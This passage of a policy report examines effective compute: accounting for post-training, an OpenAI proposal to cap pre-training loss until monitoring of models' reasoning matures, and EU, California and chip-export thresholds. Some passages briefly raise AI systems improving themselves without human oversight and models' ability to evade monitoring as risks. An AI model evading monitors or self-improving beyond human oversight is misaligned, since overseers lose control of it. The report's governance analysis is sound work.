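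A single effective-compute figure can absorb this by converting post-training into an equivalent amount of pre-training. Some of the statistical estimates do so, which is one reason they give faster progress. The alternative is to give post-training its own product:

E_pre = C_pre · a · d and E_post = C_post · a_post · d_post,

with performance depending on both. Here d_post covers the quality of practice problems and human feedback, and a_post the method of learning from them.

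The compute term at least needs separate treatment, because the rule of 6ND fails. In reinforcement learning the model first writes many answers, at about 2N FLOP per token, and then learns from some of them, at about 6N. If it writes G tokens and learns from a share s,

C_post ≈ 2NG + 6NsG.

A model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 5 trillion tokens and learns from a quarter of them uses 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for writing and 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for learning. Applying the usual rule only to the tokens used for learning would miss more than half of the total. Writing also uses hardware less efficiently, since a chip that writes answers one token at a time usually spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If a company moves chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning, its average utilization could fall while its models improve faster.

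The efficiency terms are less useful because post-training has no common measure like the loss in pre-training. Practice problems in mathematics may not improve translation, so a_post · d_post means little without a named test. The two products also do not substitute freely for each other. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, and a weak base model may produce too few of them to learn from, so a better base model can make the same post-training more effective. A similar interaction made the 780-fold example hard to divide.

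It seems best to report post-training compute separately and to quote a combined efficiency gain only for a stated benchmark. The boundary between pre-training and post-training will still be blurred, because developers also put exam-style questions and reasoning examples into pre-training data.

### The proposal to limit loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a policy. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning, and further limits would follow. He prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon answer nearly every benchmark question correctly, while OpenAI has used the same loss measure for years. He thinks AI research could see a jump in 2027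 like the one in mathematics, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep pace.

Unlike a limit stated in FLOP, a limit on loss constrains the whole product C · a · d and not just C, so a developer can't get around it with more efficient pre-training.

Kaplan also wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. But he objects to basing a limit on it, for three reasons that oaoage summarizes. Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by altering the training setup or the test format. And a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

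The first objection does not rule out a limit, because slowing part of progress still slows the total. If Ivanov's result holds for closed models, limiting the loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The third objection is more serious because the limit would change what developers do. They would have spare chips and a strong incentive to use them for post-training, so the estimate of one half, which is based on historical data, may be too optimistic.

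It is easy to show how a developer could manipulate perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because there might be good technical reasons for doing so.

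Loss and accuracy can also diverge without any manipulation. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose one model guesses 90% of tokens correctly, giving the right token a probability of 60% in those cases and 20% in the rest. Its loss is 0.62. A second model guesses 95% correctly with 99% confidence, but gives the right token a one-in-a-million chance whenever it is wrong. Its loss is higher, at 0.70, although it makes half as many mistakes. Differences this extreme are unlikely between well-trained models, so the result matters mainly when the gap in loss is small.

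Comparisons between companies would also need a correction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's loss per token is therefore lower, so it would reach an unadjusted limit first. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy. Larsen and colleagues likewise think a third party could make a shared test set fairly easily.

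They worry more about what they call an overhang. While a limit is in force, companies can keep finding better algorithms and data without using them in a more capable base model. In the notation of the six factors, E stays fixed while a · d keeps growing, so the compute requirement falls. If efficiency triples every year, after two years a developer can reach the limit with a ninth of the compute. If the developer then drops the limit and trains with the original amount of compute, effective compute jumps ninefold at once. Someone who steals the methods gets the same advantage.

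Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, even in its simplest form. They reason that a delay is useful unless the catch-up afterwards does more harm than the delay does good, and that companies could improve a flawed standard after adopting it. They would much prefer a version that also restricted research into better pre-training algorithms. Their main doubt about how long any slowdown would last is that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system better than human researchers at AI research. That system could then build stronger ones despite the limit.

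## Chip controls, compute thresholds and effective-compute triggers in rules

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on loss, which would constrain effective compute, but governments have mostly written rules about chips or FLOP. US export controls restrict hardware. Laws in the European Union and California apply once the compute used to train a model passes a threshold. From 2023, Anthropic had a rule that it would retest its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, but it removed that trigger in February 2026. The factors that a rule doesn't cover can grow without triggering it.

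### Chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The original limits covered chips that combined a high peak rate with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has slower links, and the US Commerce Department extended the controls to it in October 2023. In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, by judging licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

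Chip controls limit chip performance directly, and they limit total hardware by making good chips scarce. A developer can still use more of the weaker chips, train for longer, keep its chips busier, or improve its algorithms and data.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to argue that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target. The conclusion is reasonable, but DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which matched the H100's peak computing speed and which Nvidia could legally sell to China for a year, so the run mostly tested a restriction on the speed of links between chips. The same paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but chip bans were.

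### Compute thresholds in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission (2025) describes as risks specific to the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, current as of 27 July 2026). A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. The Commission reasons that developers can forecast the total because they allocate compute well in advance (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*).

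A lower compute threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission raised it from 10²² FLOP in a draft to 10²³ FLOP in its final guidelines of July 2025 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). To qualify, a model must also be able to generate language, images or video.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments.

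Both laws set their thresholds in training compute, so improvements in algorithmic efficiency and data quality don't count toward them. Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and is below it, although the two base models performed about equally well on standard tests. In California, most of Anthropic's frontier models would fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model, because the company gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an upper limit for most of them. A single model above the threshold would still make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law, but the company would have to publish transparency reports only for models above the threshold.

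The EU partly closed a bigger gap that distillation could have created. A developer that distils a model must count the compute of the original as well as the compute of the distillation, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). In the earlier example, training the 3-billion-parameter student took 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the 10²³ line. Adding the 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP used to train its teacher puts the student above the line too.

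The EU also has a rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says such a company generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The earlier example of reinforcement learning is just over this limit if all 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP are counted, but below it, at 1.5 × 10²⁴, if the compute for writing the answers is left out.

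An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made coverage depend partly on hardware efficiency. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs about $140 million. If the developer raised utilization above 56%, the same run would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 has no such cost test.

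### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques, and planned to track it with measures such as test-set loss.

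Anthropic also set its tests to give a warning when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to reach the capability level that worried it. A model just below the warning level in one round of tests would have at most four times as much effective compute by the next round, so it would still be below the dangerous level.

A rise in any of the six factors counts towards an effective-compute trigger. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute quadruples in about six months. If compute did not grow, efficiency alone would take 15 months to quadruple effective compute and trigger new tests, while a rule based on FLOP would never require any.

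An effective-compute trigger can miss gains from post-training, because reasoning training can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. Anthropic therefore needed a second trigger based on the calendar. It originally tested every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a fourfold rise on tests in risk-relevant domains or six months of accumulated improvements, which were counted in months because Anthropic had no metric for them. In a footnote, Anthropic calls measuring effective compute an open research question and warns that it might replace the concept.

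Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the July version has no fourfold trigger. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model. It gives no number for "significantly". The policy multiplies compute by efficiency only in a footnote, which explains what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. If normal progress is a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the total gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would make it 81-fold in the same time.

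| Rule | Quantity it acts on | What can grow without triggering it | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Chip performance, and through it hardware | Number of weaker chips, duration, hardware efficiency, algorithms, data | Relaxed for some chips in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Algorithms, data | Threshold unchanged as of July 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Compute above 10²⁶ operations | Algorithms, data | First review due by 1 January 2027 |
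| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | None of the six factors, but some gains from post-training | Trigger removed in February 2026 |

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the compute requirement falls threefold a year. After three years it has fallen 27-fold, to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose also that utilization rises from 40% to 50% over the same period.

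| | Today | After three years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 27-fold |
| Hardware efficiency | 40% | 50% | |
| Hardware requirement | 7.0 million H100-hours | 208,000 H100-hours | 34-fold |
| Time on 1,000 H100s | 293 days | 9 days | 34-fold |

A developer could then reach the capability with less than 4% of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. After a little over four years, it would need only 10²³ FLOP, the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. Chip controls weaken slightly faster than compute thresholds in this example, because they restrict hardware, and the hardware requirement falls further than the compute requirement.

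Models that do reach the threshold would also become more capable over time. After three years, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be as good as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what these two changes mean for developers with different budgets. They treat training as two conversions. Money i buys an amount of compute b, and compute produces performance p:

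b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b).

Over time, cheaper hardware provides more compute per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same compute. Training a model to a given performance therefore costs less each year, which "Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" calls the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which the paper calls the performance effect. It cites an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

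The model's main implication is that wider access does not necessarily bring smaller developers closer to the leaders. In a hypothetical case, a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, efficiency triples every year for everyone, and three developers have fixed amounts of compute.

| Developer's compute | When it reaches the capability | Effective compute after 4.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Now | 10²⁸ FLOP |
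| 10²⁵ FLOP | After 2.1 years | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | After 4.2 years | 10²⁶ FLOP |

The smallest developer eventually gets the capability, but the largest still has a hundred times as much effective compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, so governments should watch those developers most closely and use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. Stronger models could help, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. But in fields such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model isn't enough to protect against it.

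The paper later drops some of its simplifying assumptions. Leaders have increased their budgets faster than others and keep their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap. A performance ceiling narrows it, because a leader that has already solved a task gains little from further efficiency. Releasing a model's parameters gives everyone its capabilities at once.

The model is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the actual shape of the curves. The later MIT experiments suggest that some efficiency gains are larger in larger runs, so the leader may benefit more than its followers. But distillation mainly helps followers, and the 2.1-year delay could be far shorter for a company that can train on a leader's outputs.

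### The case for adjustable thresholds

The capability that a fixed number of FLOP represents changes every year, so legislators have good reason to make compute thresholds easy to update. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

The EU can change its thresholds more easily than California can. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons. Only algorithmic improvements change what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do. More efficient hardware makes such a model cheaper to train, so more developers will cross the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027,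 according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Legislature then has to adopt any change (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If a government is worried about one dangerous capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, it should lower the threshold as the compute needed for that capability falls. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as frontier training runs grow. Suppose both thresholds start at 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the capability threshold would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the frontier threshold would rise to 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period, about 3,400 times the capability threshold.

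California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law. Separate rules seem better than one threshold for both purposes. A very low threshold would also cover many weak models, since developers using the same compute get very different results. Mertens and colleagues estimated a 61-fold gap in efficiency between the best major developers and small ones.

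### Effective compute as a legal measure

Writing effective compute into law would avoid most of this adjustment for a fixed capability, because the measure already includes better algorithms and data. But it would do badly on three of the criteria for revising California's definitions listed in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*: developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

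Effective compute has no agreed measure. Under the illustrative scaling law used earlier for OpenAI's figures, the fall in loss since GPT-4 could mean a 17-fold or a 95-fold rise in effective compute, depending on the assumed loss floor. Anthropic could choose one measure and apply it consistently to its own models, but regulation has to treat competing companies alike.

A regulator could publish an official baseline and test set. That would settle the definition of effective compute, but the choice of test could greatly change the result. For instance, DeepSeek's extra training objective improved programming scores a lot but hardly changed the loss. Companies would also have a reason to train for the official test.

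Effective compute also depends on private data about methods, training text and losses. Most leading developers keep their training compute private too, and regulators could demand either figure. FLOP would still be easier to check, because an auditor can compare a developer's total with its chip-hours and electricity use. A loss is meaningful only if the auditor has access to the model and knows that the test text was not in its training data.

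The best argument for effective compute is that a fixed FLOP threshold also rests on an assumption about efficiency, that it never improves. A law could correct for this by lowering the threshold by a set factor each year, but estimates of the right factor differ too much. Central estimates range from 2.5 to 10, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to between 6.4 × 10²³ and 10²² after three years.

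Regular review seems better than an automatic formula, and compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The EU's law comes close to this, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold.

### Whether limits on compute slow efficiency gains

The arithmetic so far has treated efficiency gains as independent of how much compute researchers have. If researchers need large amounts of compute to find better methods, restricting compute would also slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If a restriction cut yearly efficiency gains from threefold to 1.7-fold, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would still take 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, about five and a half times as much as without the restriction.

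*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used to train every model for the original research paper, including ablations. It also records the combined peak performance of the hardware, calculated as the number of chips times the peak performance of each.

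| Innovation | Compute | Chips' combined peak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 TFLOP/s |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 TFLOP/s |
| ZeRO (splits a model's memory needs among chips) | Negligible | 50,000 TFLOP/s |
| Chinchilla's scaling laws | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP | Not available |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 1.19 × 10²³ FLOP | Not available |
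| Predicting several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP | Not available |

Nine of the 36 took negligible compute. Most of these let chips do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers needed only a few training steps to test them, though sometimes on hundreds or thousands of chips.

Barnett estimates that capping researchers' compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he studied, whether the cap was the compute used for GPT-2 or eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries, which already have enough hardware.

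The count treats all innovations as equally valuable, and the half ruled out isn't a random sample. Barnett's table has hardware figures for 23 innovations, ten of which used at least as much hardware as eight H100s. Eight of those ten are ways of spreading training over many chips, which would be of little use to a developer limited to eight. This supports his conclusion, but the table lacks hardware figures for ten of the twelve innovations that took more than 10²² FLOP, so it understates how restrictive a cap of eight H100s would be. At 40% utilization, eight H100s would need more than a year to repeat the Chinchilla experiments and almost four years to repeat the work on multi-token prediction.

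Neither cap would have come close to blocking the transformer, which accounts for most of the gain in the MIT experiments. The cap on FLOP would have blocked the other large gain, Chinchilla's balance of model size and data.

The GPT-2 speedrun is good evidence for Barnett's view. Its contestants have only eight H100s for each timed run, yet they cut the compute needed almost 14-fold in eight months and produced Muon, which Moonshot AI later used in a very large model.

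The opposing argument starts from what companies spend. OpenAI used less than a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024 on final training runs, and much of the rest went on experiments and other research. Barnett's figures leave out most of this work, because published papers rarely include failed attempts or later tests at larger scales. Both can be essential, because small runs are an unreliable guide to large ones. Barnett acknowledges these omissions but replies that researchers would use compute more carefully if they had less of it, so past spending may be well above what they needed.

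The compute used to develop innovations has also grown 2.5-fold a year among those that needed more than a negligible amount. If that growth continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and he thinks caps near that level may slow progress.

The EU and California thresholds would hardly affect such research, because they apply to individual models and don't limit how many smaller ones a developer trains. A hundred experiments of 10²³ FLOP each add up to 10²⁵ without any crossing a threshold. Chip controls would affect it more, because experiments and final runs use the same hardware. An experiment of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a month on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. A cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 could run about 25 of them a year, while hardware equal to all of Colossus 2 could run about 14,000. A developer short of chips could still test a few promising ideas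 at that scale, but would have to choose them far more carefully.
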